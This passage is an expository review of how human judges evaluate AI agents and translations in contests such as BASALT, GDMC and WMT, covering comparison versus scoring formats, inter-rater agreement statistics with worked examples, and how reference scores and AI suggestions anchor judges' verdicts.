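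The results for chatbots are less clear. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), Smith and colleagues tested five ways of having crowd workers judge conversations, some by rating one chatbot and others by comparing two. No method was best throughout, and the one most sensitive to differences depended on which chatbots were being compared. In one method, workers read two whole conversations and said which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. These questions can have different answers, so organisers who choose comparisons still have to decide what judges should compare.

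Before the 2026 WMT campaign, Zouhar and colleagues tested how many translations to show judges at once. The judges, all professional translators, assessed ten Japanese translations of the same English material, nine by machines and one by a human. Each judge worked with one, two, three and four translations on screen, using different documents for each setting, and scored each translation separately.

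| Translations on screen | Seconds per paragraph | Average difference between two annotators' scores | Errors marked per paragraph | Gap between best and worst system | Stability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 | 22.4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 | 17.5 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 | 16.5 | 0.80 |

Stability here means how closely rankings from random subsets of the data match the ranking from all of the data. A score of 1 means the order is the same.

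Zouhar and colleagues recommend scoring three translations at a time, which cut the time per paragraph by 31%. The difference between annotators also fell by 15%, but the gap between the best and worst systems fell by 17%, which probably explains why the ranking was hardly any more stable. This makes it less convincing to count the smaller difference between annotators as an improvement in quality, as they do. In a separate trial with one translation at a time, clearer instructions and a better scale were enough to reduce that difference by 16%.

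Annotators also marked fewer errors when they saw several translations, so some of the time they saved may have come from checking less thoroughly. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models used as judges. When given two translations together, the models tended to find fewer of the errors but ranked the translations at least as well as when they judged them one at a time. Side-by-side judging may therefore be better suited to contests than to finding errors.

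The change of format also affected the scores. The same translations from the worst system averaged 58.0 when annotators saw each one on its own and 64.5 when they saw three translations together. The human translation rose from fifth place to third. So a higher average in the 2026 campaign than in 2025 wouldn't show that translation had improved, even if the texts were equally difficult.

A translation's score also depended slightly on the others on the screen, falling by about half a point on average when one of them was stronger. Zouhar and colleagues consider this harmless because they chose the accompanying translations at random. It may matter a little more in the 2026 campaign, where the systems that keep appearing will increasingly be shown beside strong ones. In the experiment, the top two systems were only 0.6 points apart when three translations were on the screen.

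### Choosing a format

Comparisons work better than single scores when a contest only has to rank this year's entries and the brief asks for something vague, such as beauty. They suit BASALT well because a judge can watch two short videos and doesn't need to have seen the other entrants. They are also easier to collect from a large crowd in which most people judge only a few matches.

Marks make more sense than pairwise comparisons when each entry takes a long time to examine and every judge can see them all. GDMC had 11 entries on three maps in 2020, so a judge had 33 settlements to explore. Comparing every pair on every map would take 165 verdicts, but a judge who had explored the settlements could rank the 11 entries in a few minutes. Organisers could use the rankings to choose the winner, so that judges who give extreme marks don't have extra influence, and keep the marks for feedback.

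Organisers who want to measure progress over several years need either marks or comparisons with a fixed set of old entries. If they use marks, they should check whether the judges' standards have changed. GDMC publishes its old settlements, so its organisers could include a few among the new ones without telling the judges. If the old settlements get lower marks than before, the judges have become stricter. Some judges might recognise them, but even an imperfect check would be better than assuming that a 5 in 2018 and a 5 in 2022 mean the same thing.

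If the task description prohibits certain actions, judges should probably mark errors before giving an overall verdict. In BASALT's house task, for example, a judge could record the moment when an agent breaks a villager's wall. Judges are then less likely to overlook brief damage, and competitors learn exactly what went wrong.

Showing judges three episodes at once is unlikely to save as much time as showing several translations at once did. Much of that saving probably came from translators reading the source text once for several translations. The brief for a Minecraft task takes only a minute to read, and the judge still has to watch every video.

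## How far judges agree

Organisers need to know how often two judges who see the same material reach the same verdict, whether the judges compare episodes or mark them one at a time. This inter-rater agreement can be measured in several ways, and the same votes can show quite good agreement on one measure and quite poor agreement on another.

### Agreement by luck

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but often misleading, because judges sometimes agree by chance. Two people who call almost every match a draw will agree on almost every match, even if neither watches the videos.

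Suppose two judges see the same 200 matches and can vote for the left player, the right player or a draw. Each calls 160 draws and splits the other 40 votes evenly between left and right. They give the same verdict in 150 matches, so their raw agreement is 75%. Their votes might look like this:

| | Second judge: left | Second judge: draw | Second judge: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge: left | 5 | 10 | 5 |
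| First judge: draw | 10 | 140 | 10 |
| First judge: right | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Nearly all the agreement between the two judges comes from matches that both called a draw. Both named a winner in only 20 matches, and they chose different winners in ten of those. This is no better than chance, so their votes are almost useless for ranking agents.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for luck when two judges sort the same cases into categories:

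$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *p*₁ₖ and *p*₂ₖ are the shares of matches in which the first and second judge give verdict *k*. The chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is how often the judges would agree if each gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

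In the example, chance agreement is 0.80² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.66, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.26. If the judges instead called 28% of matches draws and split the rest evenly, chance agreement would be about 0.34, and the same 75% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.62. The draw rate was 80% in BASALT 2021 and 28% in its 2022 cave task, so a raw agreement of 75% would have indicated much less agreement beyond chance in 2021 than in the cave task.

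Cohen's kappa counts all disagreements as equally bad, which is a drawback for contests. If the two judges had never named opposite winners, and in all 50 of their disagreements one had voted for a player and the other had called a draw, their votes would be far more useful. With the same number of draws, however, their kappa would still be 0.26.

### More judges, missing votes and marks

When more than two judges see each match, Fleiss' kappa is the usual choice. It needs the same number of verdicts on every match, but they can come from different people each time. If *n* judges see match *i*, and *n*ᵢₖ of them give verdict *k*, the share of pairs of judges who agree on that match is

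$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)$$

If three judges vote left, left and draw, for example, one of the three pairs agrees, so *P*ᵢ is 1/3. The observed agreement is the average of *P*ᵢ over all matches. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each verdict's share of all votes. The final step is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

Contest votes are rarely that tidy. One match may have five votes and another only one. Krippendorff's alpha can deal with this, and it also lets the analyst decide how much each kind of disagreement matters:

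$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two verdicts on the same match, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two verdicts picked at random from the whole contest. Matches with only one verdict are excluded because there is no second verdict to compare it with.

For pairwise votes, it is sensible to place left, draw and right at −1, 0 and 1 and square the distance between votes. A disagreement between left and right then counts four times as much as one between left and a draw. With these distances, alpha is almost exactly 0 for the table above, and it would be about 0.38 if the judges never named opposite winners. Alpha therefore distinguishes two cases that have the same Cohen's kappa.

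For marks, such as GDMC's scores from 0 to 10, researchers commonly use the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the agents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{agent}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{agent}} + \sigma^2_{\text{severity}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The severity term in the intraclass correlation accounts for some judges being harsher than others. Suppose one judge gives three agents 3, 5 and 7, and another gives them 5, 7 and 9. The ordinary correlation between their marks is 1, because the second judge gives every agent two points more. The intraclass correlation is 0.67 with the severity term and 1 without it. Organisers can leave the term out if every judge marks every agent, since a harsh judge then lowers every agent's marks equally. They must keep it if different judges mark different agents, because some agents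 will get kinder judges than others.

An intraclass correlation also depends on who entered the contest. The same judges will look more reliable if the organisers add an expert human and an agent that acts at random, because the entrants then differ more from one another.

### Eight judges in the first GDMC contest

GDMC is one of the few agent contests whose organisers have published a figure for agreement. In 2018 eight judges marked four entries on three maps. Salge and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.51 between judges' marks across the 28 pairs of judges, which they call decent. Seven of the eight judges picked the same overall winner.

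The contest used the average of all eight judges, which should be more reliable than any one of them. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much more. If two single judges correlate at *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* judges is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With *r* = 0.51 and *k* = 8, the formula gives about 0.89, which is in principle the correlation between this panel's average scores and those of another eight similar judges. A contest can therefore get reliable averages from judges who agree only moderately, as long as it has enough of them.

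The formula behind this 0.89 assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If all eight overrate large buildings, their shared mistake makes the scores look more reliable than they are. The figure also accounts only for differences between judges and leaves out the luck of a single run per map.

The bigger problem is the small number of entries. If the correlations are between the entries' overall scores, each was calculated from only four points. For a single pair of judges, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.51 would run from about −0.88 to 0.99. Averaging over 28 pairs reduces this uncertainty less than it would if the pairs had scored different programs, because they all scored the same four.

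One outstanding entry can also produce most of the correlation. Suppose one judge gives the four entries 6, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 6, 4, 3 and 2. They agree on the winner and rank the other three in opposite order, yet their marks correlate at 0.54. GDMC's winner averaged 4.38 and the runner-up 3.08, so the published correlation of 0.51 could mostly reflect agreement about the winner.

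Salge and colleagues don't specify which marks they correlated. If they used each judge's separate marks for every map and category, there would be up to 48 per judge, but some of the agreement would come from differences between categories. Three of the four entries got their lowest average for narrative, and if all the judges consider narrative the weakest category, their marks will correlate even if they disagree about which entry is best.

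The agreement on the winner is much more convincing. If eight judges each picked one of four entries at random, the chance that at least seven would pick the same one is about 1 in 650. So the first-place result is probably reliable for this panel and these maps, but the evidence for the order of the other three entries is weak.

### Picking out the human

Studies of game-playing agents have an advantage over building contests because researchers can ask judges a question with a right answer. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, showed people two videos of a character crossing the map of a commercial video game and asked which was more likely to be human. They ran two studies with 30 judges each. All the judges in a study saw the same ten pairs, in different random orders, which makes this a much cleaner test of agreement than most contests.

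Each study included six pairs of a human player and an AI agent. On average, judges picked the human 84% of the time in one study and 77% in the other. If every judge had an 84% chance of being right on every pair, two judges would agree on 73% of pairs, because both would be right 0.84² of the time and both wrong 0.16² of the time. At 77% accuracy, they would agree on 65%. These rates correspond to kappas of about 0.46 and 0.29, assuming the human appeared equally often on each side. Actual agreement was probably somewhat higher, since some pairs must have been easier than others.

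Although these kappas are low, the majority of the 30 judges picked the human in all twelve pairs. Even five judges with 77% accuracy would reach the right majority verdict about 92% of the time if their errors were independent. Low agreement between individual judges is therefore tolerable if each match gets several votes.

Most contests require judges to compare agents with each other, though, and the judges did worse at this. In each study, the other four pairs matched a "symbolic" agent with a "hybrid" one. The symbolic agent received only a few numbers, such as its position and the direction of the goal, while the hybrid also received a coarse image of the distances around it. Judges considered the hybrid more human-like 78% of the time in one study and 62% in the other. If the 62% rate applied to every pair, two judges would agree about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected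 by chance.

Devlin and colleagues remark on how much the judges varied in these comparisons, but some of that variation is expected by chance because each person judged only four pairs. If every judge had the same 62% preference for the hybrid, chance alone would give their individual results a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. The actual figure was 30. In the study with the 78% preference, chance would give about 21 points, and the actual figure was 25. The judges may therefore have differed somewhat in taste, but by less than the raw results suggest. For the pairs with a human player, accuracy varied about as much as it would by chance, so there is little sign that some judges were much better than others.

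The judges' preference for the hybrid also differed between the studies by more than chance would easily explain, although the researchers had matched the agents' videos. They suggest that the other videos in each study may have influenced the judges.

Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, repeated the test on Mechanical Turk, showing each judge six pairs of one human and one agent. They also added a new agent, trained with penalties for sudden camera movements, hitting walls and moving too slowly. The median judge picked the human in five of six pairs against each of the two older agents, but in only three of six against the new one.

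Most of the 92 judges were probably guessing. The middle half got between two and four of the six pairs right, the same range that coin tosses would give. Judges who agree perfectly can also be 50% accurate, if they all mistake the agent for the human in the same three pairs, but then they would all have the same score, and these judges did not. They may still have made more mistakes on some pairs than on others.

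The paper also reports kappas of 0.84 and 0.78. These measure agreement between two researchers who sorted the judges' written explanations into categories such as smoothness of movement, not agreement between the judges. It is much easier to agree that a comment mentions smoothness than to agree on which video looks human.

### Recent studies of agents' work

Many agents now work with software and documents, so people judge logs and finished files instead of videos. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) collected episodes in which agents handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers. Im and a colleague independently read 120 of them, along with the company's policy, and answered three yes-or-no questions.

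| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Did it follow the policy? (first attempt) | 65.0% | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| Did it follow the policy? (after clarifying the rule) | 74.2% | 0.306 | 0.595 |
| Did it change the customer's data only when it should have, and whenever it should have? | 75.0% | 0.477 | 0.526 |

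The two readers disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 episodes, even though the agents had a written policy to follow and a definite request to satisfy, and even after the readers had clarified the policy question. The last row is a real case of 75% raw agreement. Its kappa of 0.477 falls between the two kappas in the invented example because the readers used only two verdicts and used each about equally often.

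The policy question shows how hard it can be to tell whether agreement has improved. After the first attempt, the two readers met and decided that an agent followed the policy if the final outcome complied with it, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. They then judged all 120 episodes again. Raw agreement rose by nine percentage points, but kappa fell slightly because both readers now answered "yes" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%.

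Gwet's AC1, the coefficient in the last column, nearly doubled. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes/no questions, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. This estimate falls as the answers become more one-sided, whereas kappa's rises. The version of AC1 for three verdicts would give about 0.70 for the two judges in the table of 200 matches, compared with a kappa of 0.26 and an alpha of about 0.

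The best coefficient depends on the purpose. Kappa or alpha is more informative for ranking agents, because agreeing that a match was a draw does little to put them in order. For catching rare violations, it is better to report how often judges agree on the violations themselves. Organisers should choose the coefficient before they see the votes, as Im did by planning to report both kappa and AC1. They should also publish the full table of verdicts.

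Agreement also varies a lot between qualities of the same work. In *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026), two people with software development experience graded 56 pieces of work by coding agents, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each of eleven qualities. The kappa between them was 0.62 for whether the code ran, 0.53 for the interface, 0.30 for whether the agent had implemented what the user asked for, 0.07 for robustness and 0.00 for readability. The average, weighted by importance, was 0.34. The researchers had already revised the grading instructions repeatedly to improve agreement.

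The two graders may have agreed on readability more often than the figure suggests, because kappa is exactly 0 whenever one grader gives every piece of work the same grade, however often the other grader agrees. Shi and colleagues also report that 95% of the human grades were within one point of a final reference grade, but on a scale from 0 to 2 this only rules out confusing the worst grade with the best.

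In a third study, agreement was almost perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.923. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, had three experts compare plans and code that two AI systems had written for testing other agents. One system won 79.5% of the comparisons. With that split, the experts would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so this kappa means they agreed about 97% of the time.

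The experts did not know which system had produced which work, but the difference was probably easy to see. The preferred system wrote much shorter code than its rivals, and the researchers had designed it to avoid unnecessary metrics and files. The task was closer to telling a human player from a random agent than to separating two similar competitors. The result shows that experts can agree very well about complicated work when one side is clearly better, but it does not show that they would agree as well in a typical close match.

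Larger evaluations of language models tend to report raw agreement. In *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), experts checked a sample of the public's votes. They agreed with the public in 72% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), professionals comparing work from their own fields agreed with one another 71% of the time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) estimates human agreement at 77% for choices between two AI safety research proposals.

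These percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies differ in how they treat draws and how close the competitors are. Most are between 70% and 90%, even though many of the judges are experts. If a judge must choose one of two sides and each side wins half the time, 77% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.54. Organisers of a new contest shouldn't count on much more agreement than that, and should expect less in close matches.

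### The figure BASALT could still produce

The BASALT organisers do not seem to have published an agreement coefficient for either year. Milani and colleagues analyse how long the 2022 judges took, how much they wrote and how positive their comments were. These measures do not show whether two judges would have voted the same way on the same match.

The votes in the public dataset might show how far judges agree. Each vote names the two videos the judge saw, so anyone can search for matches with more than one vote. There are probably enough of them to be useful. If the website had chosen matches evenly at random, about 135 of the 1,360 possible cave matches would have received at least two of the 722 votes. Over all four tasks, there would be more than 800 pairs of votes on the same match.

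The real level of agreement could be quite different, because the website didn't choose matches at random. Some of the repeated votes may also come from the same worker, and those would measure that worker's consistency rather than agreement between judges. Still, Krippendorff's alpha can handle uneven numbers of votes, and calculating it would cost almost nothing compared with the nearly $15,000 the organisers spent collecting them.

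An analyst should also calculate it separately for matches between two ordinary agents, since those are the hard ones to judge.

### Why judges disagree

Organisers can't decide how to respond to low agreement from the coefficient alone. A careless judge, an unclear brief and a real difference in taste can all lower it by the same amount, but each needs a different response. Sometimes agreement is low through nobody's fault, because two agents are so evenly matched that any verdict is close to a guess.

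Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to test for. Organisers can show each judge a few matches twice, some time apart, and include some matches with an obvious winner. A careless judge will often contradict their earlier votes and miss the obvious winners, while a judge with unusual taste will usually pass both checks.

Most studies rely on written answers instead. In the navigation study on Mechanical Turk, Milani and colleagues excluded responses with copied or nonsensical text and promised a bonus for good answers. BASALT's public dataset still contains the answers that the organisers removed and lists the workers who gave them. An analyst could therefore calculate agreement with and without these answers to see how much of the disagreement was due to carelessness.

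Removing judges simply because they often disagree with the majority would be a mistake. Doing so always makes the remaining judges look more reliable, but that may only be because everyone with different tastes has gone.

When judges disagree because their instructions are unclear, the disagreements tend to cluster around one kind of episode. In Im's study, for example, some customers confirmed a request and then ended the conversation before the agent carried it out. The original instructions left open whether the agent should still have carried out the request, so reading the logs more carefully would not have settled the question. The two readers later agreed that it should have, and applied this rule to all seven such episodes.

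Judges in the navigation studies also answered different questions. Those in Devlin and colleagues' study chose the video that was more likely to show a human player, while those in the later study chose the one that moved more like a human would in the real world. A human player who runs in circles for fun isn't moving as most people would in a real street, so judges who read the question differently could give opposite answers about that player without either being wrong. The later study's instructions reduced this risk by telling judges to assume that the human was competent and knew the map.

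Written reasons can show whether two judges saw different things or applied different rules, for example about how to vote when neither player has made a waterfall.

However, clearer rules can make scores less useful. Organisers could raise agreement on BASALT's house task by telling judges to count the windows, but the scores would no longer measure what the organisers care about. Showing every judge the same example can also raise agreement, even if the example is a poor one.

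Some studies resolve disagreements by having someone decide on a final answer. This works well for factual questions, such as whether an agent cancelled a booking, but is riskier for vague ones. In the study of coding agents, a third person set the reference grade after seeing the first two graders' scores and reasons. For "feature richness" (useful extras the user had not asked for), the original grades were on average 0.7 points lower than the reference on a scale of 0 to 2. The two graders agreed more closely with each other (a kappa of 0.29) than with the reference (an average kappa of 0.12). The third person seems to have understood the criterion differently, and the reference grades may simply reflect that person's view.

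Most of the disagreement that remains after these checks comes from differences in taste or from closely matched agents. To tell these two causes apart, organisers need several votes from each judge on the same kind of choice. A judge who picks plain cottages over towers in eight matches out of ten is showing a taste for cottages, but if the judge's choices look random, the agents may be equally good.

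Differences in taste aren't errors, so organisers shouldn't try to remove them through training or ask judges to discuss each match until they agree. They should recruit enough judges to represent the people whose opinion matters, and report how the votes were split. If an agent wins 60% of votes because its luck varies from seed to seed, more seeds would help to settle the result, but if it wins 60% because three fifths of people like its style, the split would remain however many episodes the judges watched.

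## Anchoring by examples, scales and reference scores

Judges may agree partly because they all saw the same example or number before they started. Anchoring is the tendency of later judgements to move towards such a reference. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations countries that were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

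The examples and reference scores in a contest are usually more relevant than a random number from a wheel of fortune, so it's harder to tell whether they inform judges or mislead them.

### How anchors enter a contest

The example videos on BASALT's 2022 form came with reasons why Milani and colleagues considered the attempts good. Suppose the example for the waterfall task had been a tall, narrow fall from a cliff. A judge who had watched it might take that for the correct kind of waterfall and mark down a broad cascade, though the brief allows both. Judges could choose whether to open the examples, and the published votes don't record who did, so nobody can compare judges who watched them with judges who didn't.

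Numbers can also anchor judges' scores. Organisers may describe the points on a scale, as Salge and colleagues did for GDMC "to somewhat anchor the scores", or show a reference episode, with a fixed score, next to each entry. A model's suggested score is a more specific anchor because it differs for each episode.

Reputation is harder to control. A judge who knows that an entry won last year may look for reasons to like it. Hiding names helps, unless the agent has a recognisable style. Automated judges can have a similar problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that revised work may still have its earlier score attached when a language model judges it.

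Pairwise comparisons protect against some of these anchors but not others. A high reference score will probably raise a judge's opinion of both episodes, so its effect mostly cancels out. The effect of an example video doesn't cancel out if only one of the two agents builds in the video's style, and neither does the effect of a reputation that only one agent has.

### A reference reply scored 100

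The most direct evidence comes from research on evaluating chatbots. Earlier researchers had found that crowd workers rated text more consistently when they compared it with a reference text scored at 100. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked whether this was only because the workers had all anchored on the reference.

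They recruited 77 workers on Mechanical Turk, who each rated 50 sets of replies that three chatbots had given in conversations from Reddit. The workers rated readability (whether a reply was fluent and easy to understand) and coherence (whether it suited the conversation), using any numbers they liked. About half of them also saw the reply from the original conversation, with a score of 100 for both qualities. Some workers rated both qualities on one screen, and others rated them on separate screens. This gave four groups:

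| Layout | Reference reply | Workers | Mean rating | Intraclass correlation, readability | Intraclass correlation, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | No | 18 | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| One screen | Yes | 22 | 72.94 | 0.921 | 0.855 |
| Separate screens | No | 18 | 61.25 | 0.874 | 0.151 |
| Separate screens | Yes | 19 | 69.02 | 0.835 | 0.727 |

Workers who saw the reference gave higher ratings in both layouts. They also agreed more in three of the four comparisons, but for readability on separate screens the intraclass correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.835. Agreement rose most for coherence on separate screens, though the starting figure of 0.151 looks odd because workers without a reference reached 0.76 for coherence on a shared screen. A few unusual workers in a group of 18 could produce a figure that low.

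The correlations also seem to describe the average of a whole group, not the agreement between two workers. Santhanam and colleagues split the first group by experience and got readability figures of 0.44 for five workers and 0.67 for thirteen. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts almost exactly these figures from the 0.74 for all eighteen. If so, two workers using one screen correlated at only about 0.14 without the reference and 0.35 with it. The four extra workers in the anchored group explain little of the rise, since they would only have raised 0.74 to about 0.78.

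The rise in mean ratings came mostly from the slower workers. Those who finished in less than the average time of 57 minutes gave nearly the same ratings with the reference as without it, 73.53 against 71.19 on one screen and 64.02 against 61.96 on separate screens. Among slower workers, the ratings were 72.35 against 39.65, and 83 against 58.75. Perhaps the slower workers were the ones who studied the reference. But only seven slower workers on the shared screen, and four on separate screens, had no reference, so these differences may owe a lot to chance. (One of the paper's tables has the numbers of fast and slow workers the other way round in three of the groups, but only these numbers fit the overall averages.)

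Higher ratings aren't necessarily distorted. On a scale with no upper limit and no reference, each worker decides what a rating of 60 means. Telling workers that an ordinary human reply is worth 100 at least gives them a unit. If the reference raised the ratings of all three chatbots equally, it wouldn't have changed their order, but the paper doesn't compare the chatbots. It also doesn't check the ratings against an outside measure of quality, so it's unclear whether judgement improved along with agreement.

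Santhanam and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the number from that of the text. This matters to organisers because they could show an example without a score. The text may well be the riskier part, because a worker who has read the original reply may reward replies that resemble it, even though most conversations could continue well in many ways.

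### Agreement without accuracy

A simple model shows how a shared anchor can make judges agree more while making them less accurate. Suppose that judges see a suggested score for each episode and give a mark that is partly their own opinion and partly the suggestion:

$$m_{ij} = (1-w)(q_i + e_{ij}) + w\,a_i$$

Here *m*ᵢⱼ is the mark that judge *j* gives episode *i*, *q*ᵢ is the episode's true quality, *e*ᵢⱼ is the judge's error, *a*ᵢ is the suggested score and *w* is the weight that judges give it. In the example below, quality, error and suggested scores all vary by the same amount, and judges who see a suggestion give it half the weight.

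| Suggested scores | Correlation between two judges' marks | Correlation between one judge's marks and true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Perfectly accurate | 0.80 | 0.89 |

When judges all see the same random suggested marks, they agree more but score less accurately. Adding judges doesn't solve this, because averaging cancels their separate errors but not the error caused by the shared suggestions. Even with unlimited judges, the average mark would correlate with true quality at only 0.71, no better than a single judge who saw no suggestions.

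If every episode has the same reference score, different judges' marks move closer together, but so do the marks of good and bad episodes, and the correlation between judges stays at 0.50. So a simple pull towards 100 wouldn't explain the higher correlations among the chatbot raters. More likely, the score gave the raters a common unit, or the reference replies, which differed between conversations, gave them a common standard for each conversation.

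### Seeing an AI's verdict first

Several recent experiments have tested how seeing a model's suggestion first affects people's judgements. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) had 410 crowd workers read excerpts from community discussions and choose which themes from a list applied. Five people labelled each excerpt. The main test used 200 excerpts about health and vaccination in New York. Workers who hadn't seen the labels picked by the language model GPT-4 chose 40% of them by majority vote. Among workers who had seen them, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the page presented the suggestions. That range includes a group who knew the suggestions came from an AI.

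The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose was 8% without suggestions and 38% when the page had already highlighted the labels. Workers who saw the highlights were also more confident, though no faster. Schroeder and colleagues warn that reporting only the agreement between these workers would make the labels look more trustworthy than they were.

Workers may have accepted some suggestions because they were right. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a language model that found examples human annotators had overlooked. But the suggestions also affected GPT-4's own score. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct labels a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. A contest could easily repeat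 this mistake by showing judges a model's predicted votes, which would make the model look better at predicting votes than it is.

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had a GPT-4-based tool mark possible errors in German translations. Professional translators corrected the marks and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. The average score was 76.7, compared with 81.8 in an earlier evaluation without the tool. Scores from two translators correlated more strongly with the tool (0.533) than without it (0.376), as did scores that the same translators gave two months apart (0.486 compared with 0.222).

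In this case, the higher agreement doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. Judged against experts' detailed error annotations, the ranking of translation systems was about as accurate with the tool as without it, and the scores for individual passages were closer to the experts'. But the highest-ranked system, like the tool, was built on GPT-4, and the tool on its own also ranked it first. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards systems that share the tool's language model, and suggest using two different models to mark errors.

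Zouhar and colleagues also inserted nonsense into some translations without letting the tool mark it. Translators who worked with the tool scored the damaged version below the original in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for those who worked without it. Yet they marked the nonsense more often (71% against 56%), so they hadn't stopped reading. Automation bias, the blind acceptance of a computer's suggestions, could still explain the more stable scores. Zouhar and colleagues rule it out because the translators gave the final scores themselves, but the translators did so after seeing the tool's marks.

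The experiment most like a judged contest is reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). In it, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 entries for a real health challenge run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The screeners saw no AI advice, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or a recommendation with written reasons. Screeners with advice were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those without it. On subjective criteria, they followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons. Experts were no less likely than the other volunteers to follow the advice.

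It's less clear whether the advice improved the decisions. The team's later paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that people did better with either kind of advice than with none, and that adding reasons brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer analysis that compares the decisions with those of an independent expert panel. In that analysis, only the recommendations without reasons helped, and the reasons led people to reject more entries that the panel would have passed. The analyses differ on whether explained advice is better than none, but neither found that adding reasons helped. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that explanations made people no more accurate than a bare prediction did.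 Organisers who show judges a model's verdict should probably leave out its reasons.

When an AI's advice is good, it is hard to separate sensible trust from anchoring. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, avoided this problem by using choices with two defensible answers. Fifty specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent, and a coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour. On the analytical choices, the specialists followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An agent that argues its case during a long piece of work influences people more than a number beside a video does, so the effect on contest judges could be much smaller.

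When the specialists justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Written justifications like BASALT's would therefore be a poor way to catch judges who had asked a chatbot for its opinion first.

*WhoSaidIt* hid the model's answers until people had made their own first judgement. This works only if the first judgement is the one used. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the agent's preference also led people to abandon a side they had already taken, so a contest that lets judges revise their votes after seeing a model's verdict should rank entries by the original votes.

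### Choosing and testing an anchor

There is a good case for deliberately giving judges some anchors. Reference episodes with agreed scores define what the numbers mean and make marks from different panels comparable. They also help new judges, who may not know whether a crooked pen with one cow in it is a poor attempt or an unusually good one.

Teachers and exam boards often train markers with scored examples. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), graders first studied two example essays with suggested scores and detailed reasons. They were also more likely to get a bonus if their scores resembled those of other graders. This combination is risky because the examples were the one standard that each grader knew the others had seen. A grader who wanted the bonus had a reason to judge essays by that standard, even when an essay was good in a different way.

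For the waterfall task, organisers could show judges two good waterfalls that look very different and one failed attempt, and explain all three using only the words of the brief. Judges would then have a standard without comparing every entry to a single model. This seems better than showing one excellent example, but it needs testing.

A proper test would randomly assign judges to see the anchor or not, then have both groups judge the same episodes. The groups need to be separate because judges can't forget an example once they've seen it. The organisers would then compare each group's verdicts with an outside criterion. For the animal pen, that could be a check of the game world that the pen holds two animals of the same species. For the waterfall, it could be the verdicts of experienced players who had watched every video in full and never seen the anchor. If the anchored judges agreed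 more with one another but no more with the criterion, their higher agreement would be no reason to keep the anchor. A third group could see a different example of equal quality, and if the ranking changed with the example, the anchor would be too strong.

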